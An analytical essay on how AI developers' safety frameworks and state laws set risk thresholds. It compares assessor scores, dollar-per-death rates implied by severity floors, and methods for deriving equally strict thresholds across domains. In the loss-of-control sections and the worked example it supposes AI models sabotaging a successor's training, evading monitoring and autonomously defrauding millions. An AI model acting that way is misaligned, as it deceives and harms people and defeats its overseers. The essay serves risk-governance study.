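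SaferAI also looked at which dangers developers leave out and why. Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four domains, and most don't explain the choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they exclude. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy and self-replication because, it says, studies of them lack mature methods. That justifies more research but doesn't show that the danger is small. SaferAI criticizes OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for including a danger without explaining why the excluded ones fail them. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which has given reasons for leaving out nuclear weapons.

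According to GovAI, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. It also points out that cyber was never a formal category in the old policy, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic therefore had no cyber threshold to remove, but it did drop its stated intention to keep assessing cyber capabilities.

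The same edition changed the strictness for automated research. Anthropic used to have two thresholds in this domain, and the lower one applied to a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. Version 3.0 has a single threshold based on the old upper one, which was two years of AI progress in one year. The first trigger therefore comes later, while Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. This comparison is sounder than most because the old and new thresholds are in the same domain, so no conversion between units is needed.

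Developers are also more precise in some domains than in others. In the Future of Life Institute's notes on Anthropic and OpenAI, the only capability thresholds with numbers are for automated research, probably because a rate of progress is easy to state as a multiple. Google DeepMind had also given a doubling as an example for automated research, but removed it in September 2025. A precise threshold is not necessarily strict, though, and OpenAI's fivefold threshold is exact but lenient.

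The experts on the 2026 index panel praised Meta's analysis of threats in general but flagged its framework as inadequate on chemical and biological risks. This was their one judgement about a particular domain, and it is unclear from the published summary whether they thought the threshold too high, the wording too loose or the safeguards too weak.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for leaving unclear whether a novice or an expert is using the model, which it says matters for both cyber and CBRN. The criticism fits cyber better, since most of the biological thresholds do specify who gets help. A tester who pairs the model with a beginner may conclude that it is safe, even though an expert could use the same model to break into a system.

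Even within one domain, outsiders struggle to compare developers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists further differences between frameworks, including how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. None of these sources estimates how much harm a developer's thresholds allow in one domain compared with another.

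### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored what developers wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Anthropic, by contrast, had a private list of CBRN capabilities that was more precise than its published criteria.

SaferAI checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was, which is a more serious limit for assessing stringency. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could define its thresholds clearly, score well, and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

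In its criterion for risk tolerance, SaferAI asks developers to state a tolerance for every domain, but adds that the tolerances "need not differ between risk domains". It suggests that biological risk could be measured in deaths and cyber risk in economic damage. Suppose a developer accepted a yearly chance of one in a thousand that its model would contribute to a biological attack that killed a thousand people, and a chance of one in ten for a cyber attack with the same toll. The expected harm would be one death a year from biology and a hundred from cyber. The developer would satisfy the criterion with a cyber tolerance a hundred times looser than its biological one.

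The marks also involve judgement. On SaferAI's scale, 25% means a developer has partially addressed a criterion and 50% means it has moderately addressed it, and reasonable people could disagree about which applies. SaferAI finds, for instance, that no developer sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate. But xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks very much like one. SaferAI published its reasoning for each score, so others can challenge it. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

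Rankings differ between assessors, and even between parts of the same assessment:

| Developer | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

An overall grade is a poor guide to the quality of a company's thresholds. Anthropic leads overall but only ties with Google DeepMind and xAI on the criteria that deal with thresholds. Meta finishes a point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's overall scores but behind it in the 2026 index. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on explicit commitments, since other raters also credit safety research and reports on individual models. The index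 panel, which could weight its indicators as it liked, gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, one step below xAI, although neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a framework.

These assessments are also partly out of date. Developers have since replaced all five framework versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed, including OpenAI's from December 2023 and xAI's draft from February 2025. SaferAI scored Anthropic's version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 in February 2026. Its scores for Google DeepMind and xAI cover their revisions of September and August 2025, respectively. Its score for OpenAI remains the most applicable, because OpenAI was still using its April 2025 thresholds in August 2026.

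The 2026 index is more recent, but its evidence stops on 3 June, before Anthropic's version 3.4. The index reports that Meta has updated its framework and has provisions on loss of control, a risk for which it had no threshold in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures in SaferAI's study are not its latest.

### Would numbers be false precision?

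Developers can reply that no one knows enough to justify exact figures. Google DeepMind described its levels for misalignment as exploratory and for illustration only. GovAI reports that Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for more distant capability levels because it had come to see this as "overly rigid". A badly chosen number might also do harm if a company stopped looking for risks once its model scored below that number.

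Some vagueness is deliberate and sensible. Meta withholds the details of how an attacker could carry out its threat scenarios. A precise public list of the laboratory skills that worry a company could help an attacker. This argument is weaker for automated research, because publishing a rate of progress reveals nothing an attacker could use.

Collman and colleagues answer that a developer should publish its estimate, even if it is a guess, and show how uncertain it is. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. The comparison is limited because rocket engineers can learn from past failures, while AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

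But much of the vagueness has nothing to do with forecasting. OpenAI could define a "reasonably hardened" target by listing the defences such a target has. Setting a tolerance means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and a company can do that before it knows how to measure whether it is staying within the limit. The worry about false precision is a fair reason to leave out estimates, but it only weakly justifies leaving out tolerances.

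Loose wording also has a drawback that this defence leaves out. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. A vaguer threshold makes it easier to act on such an incentive without breaking any rule.

### Documented vagueness, inferred unevenness

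Assessors with different methods and sympathies agree that the frameworks are vague, and anyone can confirm this by reading them. The percentage scores are less certain, because another team would choose different criteria and weights. But SaferAI's finding that no developer it studied pairs a size of harm with a probability doesn't depend on the weights.

Unevenness is harder to establish than vagueness. Assessors have documented that developers cover some dangers and omit others, and SaferAI's scores show that developers describe their safeguards against misuse more fully than those against loss of control. Neither finding measures how stringent the thresholds are. Comparing their stringency would require estimating the harm that models just below each threshold could do, and none of these assessments includes such an estimate.

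The claim that the thresholds differ in stringency is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because, as Koessler and colleagues argued, thresholds set without reference to risk may allow different amounts of it. But the inference doesn't show which domain has the more lenient threshold, or by how much. The median of 6% for loss of control might mean that developers accept more risk there, but it might equally mean that they don't yet know what to write or that they expect the danger later. A developer with a long and careful chapter on biology could still allow more expected harm from biology than from any other domain.

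## Comparing deaths, dollars and loss of control

To tell whether two thresholds are equally strict, an analyst has to compare the harms they are meant to prevent. Biological attacks mainly kill people and cyber attacks mainly cost money, so the analyst has to decide how much financial damage is as bad as one death. Developers and lawmakers rarely discuss that question openly, but several have published numbers that imply an answer.

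A severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework or law counts as severe or catastrophic. Many floors are set at a number of people or a sum of money, so the two amounts mark the same boundary. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied rate in dollars per person.

### The implied rates

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its floor at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On the lowest reading of both plurals (2,000 people and $200 billion), this implies $100 million per person. The wording also allows rates from about $20 million (just under 10,000 people and $200 billion) to about $500 million (2,000 people and just under $1 trillion). OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The 2023 edition, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, gave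 the same sum of money but only "many individuals" for the number of people, so no rate can be calculated from it.

OpenAI also has a much lower floor for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new rules in California and the EU. The *Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The implied rate is $20 million a death.

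Those figures match California's SB 53, a law on transparency at frontier AI companies. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, the law's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of people again gives $20 million a person.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as amended, has the same two numbers as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act's floor was 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, which implied $10 million a person.

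In August 2025, xAI (2025) set its floor at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which also implied $10 million per death. In December, xAI (2025) dropped these figures and quoted California's definition instead. The current edition from xAI (2026), in force since 30 June, mentions "severity thresholds" but gives no number.

| Floor | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
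| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | $20 million |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
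| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 dead | Over $1 billion | $10 million |

Anthropic gives no figure in its policy and deals with legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The closest the policy comes to a floor is the comparison with COVID-19 in its threshold for new weapons. The pandemic killed millions of people and did enormous economic damage, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show how much economic damage is equivalent to a death.

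### How the rates compare with government practice

US agencies put an explicit price, called the value of a statistical life, on reducing the risk of death. It is the amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $140 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14 million to prevent one expected death. Economists often estimate this value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

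The US Department of Transportation's guidance valued a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024. The department updates this figure for inflation and incomes, and other agencies set their own, so $14 million is a reasonable round number for 2026. xAI's old rate was somewhat below that, and California's is about 40% above it. OpenAI's $100 million is about seven times as high, and even the lowest reading of OpenAI's floor is above the government's value.

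The higher the rate, the more financial damage a floor allows relative to deaths. At OpenAI's rate, a cyber attack has to do $200 billion in damage to be as severe as an attack that kills 2,000 people. At the government's value, it has to do only $28 billion. A cyber attack that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would therefore fall below OpenAI's floor, although at the government's value it would be more than three times as severe as the attack that killed 2,000 people.

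The minimum harm set by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 40 times the legal minimum for casualties and at least 200 times the legal minimum for financial damage. Using OpenAI's minimum instead of the legal one therefore excludes more of the harm that cyber attacks typically do than of the harm that CBRN weapons do.

The choice of rate matters most for attacks that do tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and less for the worst cases. OpenAI associates its Critical biological threshold with threats that could cause millions of deaths. One million deaths would equal $100 trillion at OpenAI's rate, which is close to a year's output of the world economy, and $14 trillion at the government's. A purely financial cyber attack is unlikely to reach either figure.

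### Limits of the inference

A floor determines which risks a policy or law covers. The people who set it may pick two round numbers without dividing one by the other, so the ratio shouldn't be read as a statement of willingness to pay. New York's amendment halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied dollars per person. The legislature was adopting California's definition, and it is very unlikely that it had also decided to double the value it placed on each person. xAI's implied rate doubled in four months for the same reason.

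The floors in the state laws also serve a narrow purpose. Cooley describes the amended New York law as focused on transparency and reporting, with no prescriptive limits on deployment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's floor therefore helps determine which risks a developer has to be honest about, and it isn't a measure of how much harm the state will tolerate.

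Some floors count injuries together with deaths. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would exceed California's floor, so the $20 million rate applies to each death or serious injury. Since a death is worse than an injury, the implied value of a death should be at least that high, which would widen the gap with the government's figure.

Dollar thresholds also differ somewhat in the losses they cover. OpenAI's main framework refers to economic damage, while California's law refers to property damage or loss. If an outage stopped a port for a month, the lost trade would clearly be economic damage, but a court might not treat all of it as lost property.

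Finally, a floor equates harm to people with money only at its limits, and it doesn't add the two together. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage falls below both of California's limits. If the law valued each death at $20 million, the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the dollar limit.

For these reasons, the rates don't show what anyone thinks a life is worth. But a floor has the same effect whether or not the people who set it considered the rate. A company that applies OpenAI's floor as written would exclude a $100 billion cyber loss.

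### A hospital outage

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyber attack shuts down the computers of a large hospital group. Over the next month, 60 patients die because ambulances had to go elsewhere or treatment came too late, and recovery costs $300 million. At $14 million a death, the total harm is about $1.1 billion.

The conversion is easy here, but counting the deaths is hard. Death certificates are unlikely to mention the cyber attack, so an analyst has to compare that month's deaths with the number expected without the attack. An analyst who counted only the recovery costs would miss almost three-quarters of the harm and conclude that the cyber threshold was stricter than it is.

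In California, the classification also depends on who carried out the attack. The definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, but it covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or the incident involves the model evading the control of its developer or user. Sixty deaths from a cyber attack would exceed the floor if the model ran the attack by itself, but they would generally not count if criminals directed the model at every step. The law therefore treats help with weapons more strictly than help with hacking, even though it applies the same numbers to both.

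### A $50 billion fraud

Suppose a model tricks ten million people out of $5,000 each, and nobody dies. The $50 billion loss is equivalent to 500 deaths at OpenAI's rate, 2,500 at California's, about 3,600 at the government's and 5,000 at xAI's old rate. It is below the floor in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but 50 times the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

It is less clear whether California's law would cover the fraud. The law lists theft by false pretense, but again only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the losses must come from a single incident. A lawyer could argue that ten million deceptions are ten million separate incidents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places theft by an autonomous model under loss of control, so the fraud's domain could depend on how closely a person supervised the model.

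Economists would also object to counting all $50 billion as damage, because fraud moves money from victims to criminals rather than destroying it. On a strict accounting, the loss to society consists of things like wasted effort, extra security and lost trust, and might be far below $50 billion. However, few people would want a safety policy to count the criminals' gains as a benefit, and losing $5,000 may ruin a poor family. The conversion still works, but it depends on a moral choice about whose losses and gains count.

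### Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". When a model tampers with its successor's training, for example, nobody dies and no property is damaged that day. The sabotage could therefore be complete without meeting any severity floor set in deaths or dollars.

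An analyst could still try to convert it into deaths or dollars by multiplying the rise in probability by the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a billion people. If the sabotage raises its probability by 1 in 1,000, that adds a million expected deaths, or $14 trillion at the government's value per life. If it raises the probability by 1 in a million, that adds 1,000 expected deaths, or $14 billion. The result depends on a rise in probability that nobody can measure, and Anthropic's word "substantially" fits either case. xAI writes in its June 2026 framework that the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict.

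Better forecasts would not fully solve the problem. The outage and the fraud are outcomes, so an analyst can estimate how bad they are and then how likely they are. The sabotage changes the likelihood of later harm, so its severity depends on a second forecast of what other people and systems will do.

The value of a statistical life also stops making sense at this scale. It measures what people would give up for a slightly lower risk of death. Multiplying $14 million by the world's roughly eight billion people gives more than $110,000 trillion, or about a thousand years of current world output. Nobody could pay that, so the figure can't describe anyone's willingness to pay. Some feared outcomes of loss of control would involve few deaths, such as a world in which humans survived but could no longer correct the systems that ran it.

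OpenAI has not published a conversion either. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines levels for loss of control by what a model can do, such as evading monitoring or acquiring resources against active countermeasures, and doesn't specify how much harm would result. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of these risks but doesn't state the units. In the Preparedness Framework, it tracks self-improvement partly because it sees a plausible route to severe harm. It must therefore have judged that faster AI research could do damage on the scale of its floor for severe harm, although it gives no figure in deaths or dollars for this risk.

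### Whether these harms belong on one scale

Some people would refuse to measure deaths, financial losses and loss of human control on one scale. A company can't compensate the dead as it can the victims of a fraud. A firm that prices deaths may start to treat them as a cost of doing business, particularly when the people at risk never agreed to the price. Loss of human control might also be a different kind of harm from financial loss, as losing the right to vote is. On this view, a developer should set a separate limit for each kind of harm, because there is no exchange rate between them.

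The usual reply is that developers already rank these harms when they choose their thresholds. In the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that developers without explicit risk tolerances define acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that this makes the choice hard for outsiders to scrutinize. A developer that would halt development over one danger but only publish a report about another has in some way ranked the two, even if it refuses to state an exchange rate between them.

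This reply is right about the need to compare harms, but it proves less than it may seem to. A developer might protect more heavily against biological misuse because filters for biology questions work well, rather than because it considers the harm worse. Ranking harms also doesn't require putting a price on them. Most people would consider a pandemic worse than a $50 billion fraud without knowing how many dollars a life is worth.

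For deaths and money, an analyst can answer much of the objection by testing whether the conclusion changes across a range of rates. The floors above run from $10 million to $100 million a person. If a cyber threshold allows more harm than a biological one at both ends of that range, the exact rate doesn't matter. If the order reverses within the range, the analyst can report the rate at which it does. Sabotage has no comparable range to test, so it is more honest to report it separately, stating the assumed catastrophe and the assumed rise in its probability. If it were added to the total, it could dominate or barely register depending on a guess.

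## Equal expected harm at the trigger

By one standard, two thresholds are equally strict if a model just below one adds the same expected harm as a model just below the other over the same period. The comparison uses these models because they are the most dangerous ones a developer can release without adding safeguards.

For a single domain, the quantity to compare is:

added expected harm per year = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

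Here *h* is the size of a harmful outcome, *p*₁ is the probability that it happens within the year if the developer releases the model, and *p*₀ is the probability if the developer doesn't. The sum covers every harmful outcome in the domain. For example, if a model raises the yearly probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1% to 1.2%, and changes nothing else, it adds 20 expected deaths a year.

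The result depends on which safeguards the analyst counts. The analyst should include defences that exist anyway, such as vaccines and software updates, but not the safeguards that the threshold triggers, because a model below the threshold isn't required to have them. Safeguards that a developer chooses to apply to weaker models, such as ordinary refusals, are a harder case. Suppose a model just below the biological threshold adds 80 expected deaths a year without refusals and 20 with them, while a model just below the cyber threshold adds 50 and never refuses. The biological threshold is then more lenient as written but stricter in practice. To measure what a framework permits, the analyst should use 80, since the developer could drop its voluntary refusals without breaking any rule.

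### Deriving thresholds from a tolerance

Koessler and colleagues set out a three-step procedure. A developer or regulator first sets a risk tolerance. Analysts then build risk models that connect capabilities to harm. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, and that level becomes the threshold. If the thresholds for biology, cyber and autonomy all came from one tolerance in the same units, they would be equally strict even if their wording differed.

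Koessler and colleagues think tolerances should inform developers' decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. For now, they recommend that companies use tolerances to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. If risk estimates improve, they think tolerances should play a more direct part.

This advice is sensible, but it allows thresholds to differ in strictness. A developer could derive a cyber threshold from its tolerance, raise the threshold for commercial reasons, and still describe it as informed by the tolerance. Outsiders could notice only if the developer published both the derived threshold and the one it chose.

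In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI add safeguards to the derivation. They treat tolerance, capability and safeguards as linked, so that fixing any two determines the third. If the tolerance is 50 expected deaths a year and a model without safeguards would add 500, its safeguards have to prevent at least 90% of the harm. Two domains with equally strict triggers could still have unequal risk if safeguards prevented 90% of the harm in one and 50% in the other. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice capability is usually the quantity they can adjust.

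Campos and colleagues prefer a risk tolerance that gives both a probability and a severity for a stated period. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability for a described scenario, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That wording covers everything from a water pump that stops for an hour to a national blackout, so nobody could compare it with a biological tolerance without specifying how severe the damage is. They also allow severity to be measured in money for cyber and in casualties for biology.

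*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, focuses more on whether thresholds work in practice. It recommends making them specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. It also proposes several levels before risk becomes intolerable, as a margin of safety. Agreement between evaluators is a good test of clarity, but a clear biological threshold can allow a very different amount of harm from a clear cyber threshold.

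More recently, Stelling and colleagues argued that developers should use risk modelling to show that each pairing of a capability limit with a safeguard limit keeps residual risk below the tolerance. This would help most with comparisons between domains, because outsiders could read the expected harm from the published models.

These proposals supply a method but leave others to choose the numbers. Koessler and colleagues' sample tolerance says the likelihood of "X amount of economic damage" must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Campos and colleagues prefer to state the tolerance as an X% chance of $Y million in damage, and the Berkeley researchers' sample also uses letters in place of percentages.

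### A worked example

Suppose a regulator tolerates 50 added expected deaths a year in each of three domains. The figures here are invented, and each domain has only one harmful event. A biological attack would kill 100,000 people. A cyber attack would do $10 billion in damage, equivalent to 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A loss-of-control event would kill 10 million people. Dividing 50 by the size of each event gives the added yearly probability the regulator would allow.

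| Domain | Size of event, in deaths | Added probability allowed per year | Capability at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100,000 | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 3.5% of trained beginners complete production, up from 1% |
| Cyber | 1,000 (equivalent) | 0.05 (1 in 20) | Criminal groups break in 6% of the time, up from 1% |
| Loss of control | 10 million | 0.000005 (1 in 200,000) | The model evades monitoring 5% of the time |

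A risk model converts each probability into the capability in the last column. In biology, suppose 200 groups a year try to carry out such an attack, and each has a one in a million chance of success without the model. An added probability of 0.0005, divided among 200 groups, is 2.5 in a million each, so the model may raise a group's chance from 1 to 3.5 in a million. If the model helps only with production, and 1% of beginners would complete that step unaided, the threshold is reached when 3.5% complete it with the model's help. Testers could check for this in a trial with a harmless substitute.

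Testing each step of an attack separately can mislead. If an attack has four steps and the model doubles the chance of completing each one, the chance of success rises sixteenfold. By the same calculation, that would add 300 expected deaths a year, six times the tolerance, although a doubling at any single step might look tolerable.

For cyber, suppose 100 criminal groups attack large companies each year. Each has a 1% chance of breaking in, and one break-in in a hundred spreads far enough to do $10 billion in damage. The expected number of such disasters is 0.01 a year without the model. The tolerance allows another 0.05, so the success rate for break-ins may rise to 6%. Analysts could find out which hacking skills would have that effect through a structured survey of experts, as Campos and colleagues suggest. In their example, experts identify which cybersecurity task a model would have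 to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

For loss of control, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has harmful goals and acts on them, and a 1 in 100 chance that undetected sabotage ends in catastrophe. The model could then evade monitoring up to 5% of the time without exceeding the tolerance. This threshold is much less stable than the other two. If the chance of harmful goals were 1 in 10, the limit on evasion would fall to 0.5%. If it were 1 in 10,000, even a model that always evaded monitoring would stay within the tolerance, so the threshold would never apply.

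The cyber threshold depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a death. At OpenAI's implied value of $100 million per death, the $10 billion attack would be equivalent to only 100 deaths, and the tolerance would allow an added probability of 0.5 a year. Few people would accept an even chance of such a disaster each year, which is a reason to doubt the dollar value or the tolerance.

All three thresholds allow the same expected harm, but the probabilities they allow differ by a factor of up to 10,000. A developer that applied one phrase, such as "significantly more likely", to every domain would therefore be stricter in some domains than in others.

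### How splitting a domain loosens it

If each domain has its own tolerance, the total risk allowed depends on how many domains there are. In the example, three domains at 50 expected deaths a year each give a total of 150. If the regulator split autonomy into two domains, automated research and harmful action by AI systems, as OpenAI did in 2025, the total would rise to 200 even though nobody had decided to accept more risk.

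American rules for rocket launches had this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects, each of 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards together, which was still in the FAA rules as of May 2025.

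Under the old limits, a launch with an expected 40 casualties per million from debris and none from other hazards would have failed, while one with 29 from each of the three hazards, a total of 87, would have passed. Adding a fourth hazard with its own limit would also have raised the permitted total from 90 to 120. The combined limit is slightly looser than the sum of the old ones, but it doesn't increase when analysts divide the hazards more finely.

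The same reform also changed the rules for vehicles that go into orbit and come back. They used to have one limit for the entire mission, and the FAA gave launch and reentry separate ones. It argued that they are separate events, and that a single limit made the reentry calculation depend needlessly on the chance of a failed launch. ACTA, an organization that commented on the proposal, pointed out that a vehicle that reached orbit but could not begin its planned return would eventually fall uncontrolled, and neither limit would cover the danger. The FAA accepted the point but replied that the law lets it regulate only deliberate reentries.

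AI frameworks could have similar gaps. If an AI system broke into a laboratory's computers and used its equipment to make a pathogen, the deaths might count under biology, cyber or autonomy. If each team left the deaths to another team, nobody would count them. Counting them in all three categories would make the thresholds stricter than the tolerance requires.

The remedy is to fix the total first and then assign each route to harm to one domain. But a fixed total doesn't determine how to share it out. Equal shares for biology, cyber and autonomy follow from the equal-harm standard only after someone has decided that these are the right three categories, and the standard offers no help with that decision. (An economist would also ask whether equal shares prevent the most harm for the money.)

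A limit on total expected harm also has to specify whose harm it covers. The FAA's limit applies to each launch, so the yearly risk grows with the number of launches. Similarly, if five AI developers each kept to 50 expected deaths a year in biology, together they could add 250. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, which no developer can enforce alone. Under that definition, one company's tolerance is at most a share of society's.

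### Time windows and baselines

A cyber attack can cause harm within days of a model's release, while a weapons programme may take years to do so. A tolerance that covers one year will therefore tend to include harm from the cyber attack but not from the weapons programme.

Suppose a new model helps a group that needs three years to build a biological weapon. The model adds nothing to the probability of an attack in those three years, then adds 0.0015 in each of the next two. With 100,000 deaths per attack, it adds no expected deaths in the first year but 300 over five years, an average of 60 a year. Now suppose another model adds 50 expected deaths from cyber attacks in its first year and none later, because defenders fix the flaws. Its five-year average is 10 a year. The cyber model therefore looks more dangerous over one year but less dangerous over five.

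The longer window is better for comparing domains, particularly if the developer publishes the weights, which it can't withdraw after discovering a slow programme. But the analyst then has to predict who will have access to which models five years from now. A reasonable compromise is to report both figures and treat a large difference between them as a warning.

Baselines that include rivals' models allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Suppose six developers release models one after another, and each model adds 40 expected deaths a year compared with the best model already available. Each release stays within the tolerance of 50, but together the six add 240 expected deaths a year.

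This drift can also make initially equal thresholds unequal. If developers compete to release better coding models but filter out dangerous biological knowledge, rivals' models will raise the cyber baseline faster than the biological one. The cyber threshold would then come to permit much more harm than the biological one, even if every developer kept applying the same tolerance.

A moving baseline still shows how much harm one developer could prevent by holding back. But a tolerance shared by the whole industry has to cover the total harm added by all models, and measuring that requires a fixed baseline such as OpenAI's.

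### Where the number could come from

Regulators of other hazards have set many numerical limits, which might seem to offer AI a ready-made tolerance. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, collected such limits for the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). The agency wanted to know how to judge proposals to carry natural gas by rail. Many of the limits are formulas that give the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a certain number of people. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the formulas give these upper limits:

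| Limit | What it applies to | Highest acceptable frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | A hazardous installation | 1 in a million |
| NFPA 59A, a US fire-safety standard | A liquefied natural gas plant | 1 in a million |
| Belgium | A hazardous installation | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | A fixed site | 1 in a billion |
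| Switzerland | A fixed site or 100 metres of road tunnel | 1 in a billion |

The strictest limits are 100,000 times tighter than the loosest. The gap is partly due to scope, since the British limit covers transport near whole communities while the Dutch one covers a single site. Even if the Netherlands had a thousand sites, each exactly at its limit, the combined frequency would be one in a million, a hundred times lower than the British figure.

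The Sandia researchers recommended applying a limit to a gas train's entire route rather than to each kilometre. With a limit per kilometre, a long route could pass while a short one with the same expected number of deaths failed. A limit per AI model or per query would have the same defect.

Countries also disagree about whether equal expected harm is the right standard. In the British, Hong Kong and American formulas, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer, so the number of deaths multiplied by the highest acceptable frequency is constant. The Sandia researchers call this "risk neutral". In the Belgian, Dutch and Swiss formulas, such an accident has to be a hundred times rarer. If the regulator in the worked example used that rule and kept the cyber limit at 0.05, the limit for the biological attack would fall from 0.0005 to 0.000005. The regulator would then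 be deliberately permitting a hundred times less expected harm at the biological threshold than at the cyber one.

Most of these formulas also cover only accidents much smaller than the catastrophes that AI developers worry about. Switzerland's upper limit extends only to 10,000 deaths. Hong Kong and Belgium don't permit installations that could cause an accident with more than 1,000 deaths, whatever its probability. The Sandia researchers observe that it may be impossible to prove that the frequency of an accident is exactly zero. A similar ban for AI would rule out any model that made a large biological attack even slightly more likely.

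One way regulators choose a number is to compare a new hazard with risks that people already face. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a person's existing risk of sudden death. In 1983, the risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit became 5 in 10 million. Applied to all 340 million people in the United States, that limit would allow 170 deaths a year. But the rule is meant for people who live near a reactor, and nobody has agreed to that risk for the whole population.

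The FAA raised its limit based on the experience of the US Air Force, which had conducted over 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 per million before concluding that it could safely raise that limit. That record is limited evidence of safety, because even if every launch had reached the limit for all three hazards, the total expected number of casualties would have been only 0.45, so a clean record was likely anyway. AI developers have a far shorter record with models of roughly constant ability, since each generation can do more than the last.

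A third way is to weigh costs against benefits. The Sandia researchers rejected this for gas trains, partly because it requires putting a price on a human life, but comparing cyber and biological harms in a single unit requires that anyway.

A regulator should not state its tolerance more precisely than the risk can be estimated. The FAA rounds its estimates to one significant figure, so a launch with 149 expected casualties per million is rounded down to 100, which is within the limit. ACTA objected that this in effect raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that more digits would be meaningless. The Delta II had flown 227 times before one launch, yet valid methods gave estimates of that launch's chance of failure ranging from under 2% to over 4%. Estimates of AI risk rest on much less evidence, so a finding that one threshold allows 50 expected deaths a year and another allows 80 would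 be no evidence that they differ.

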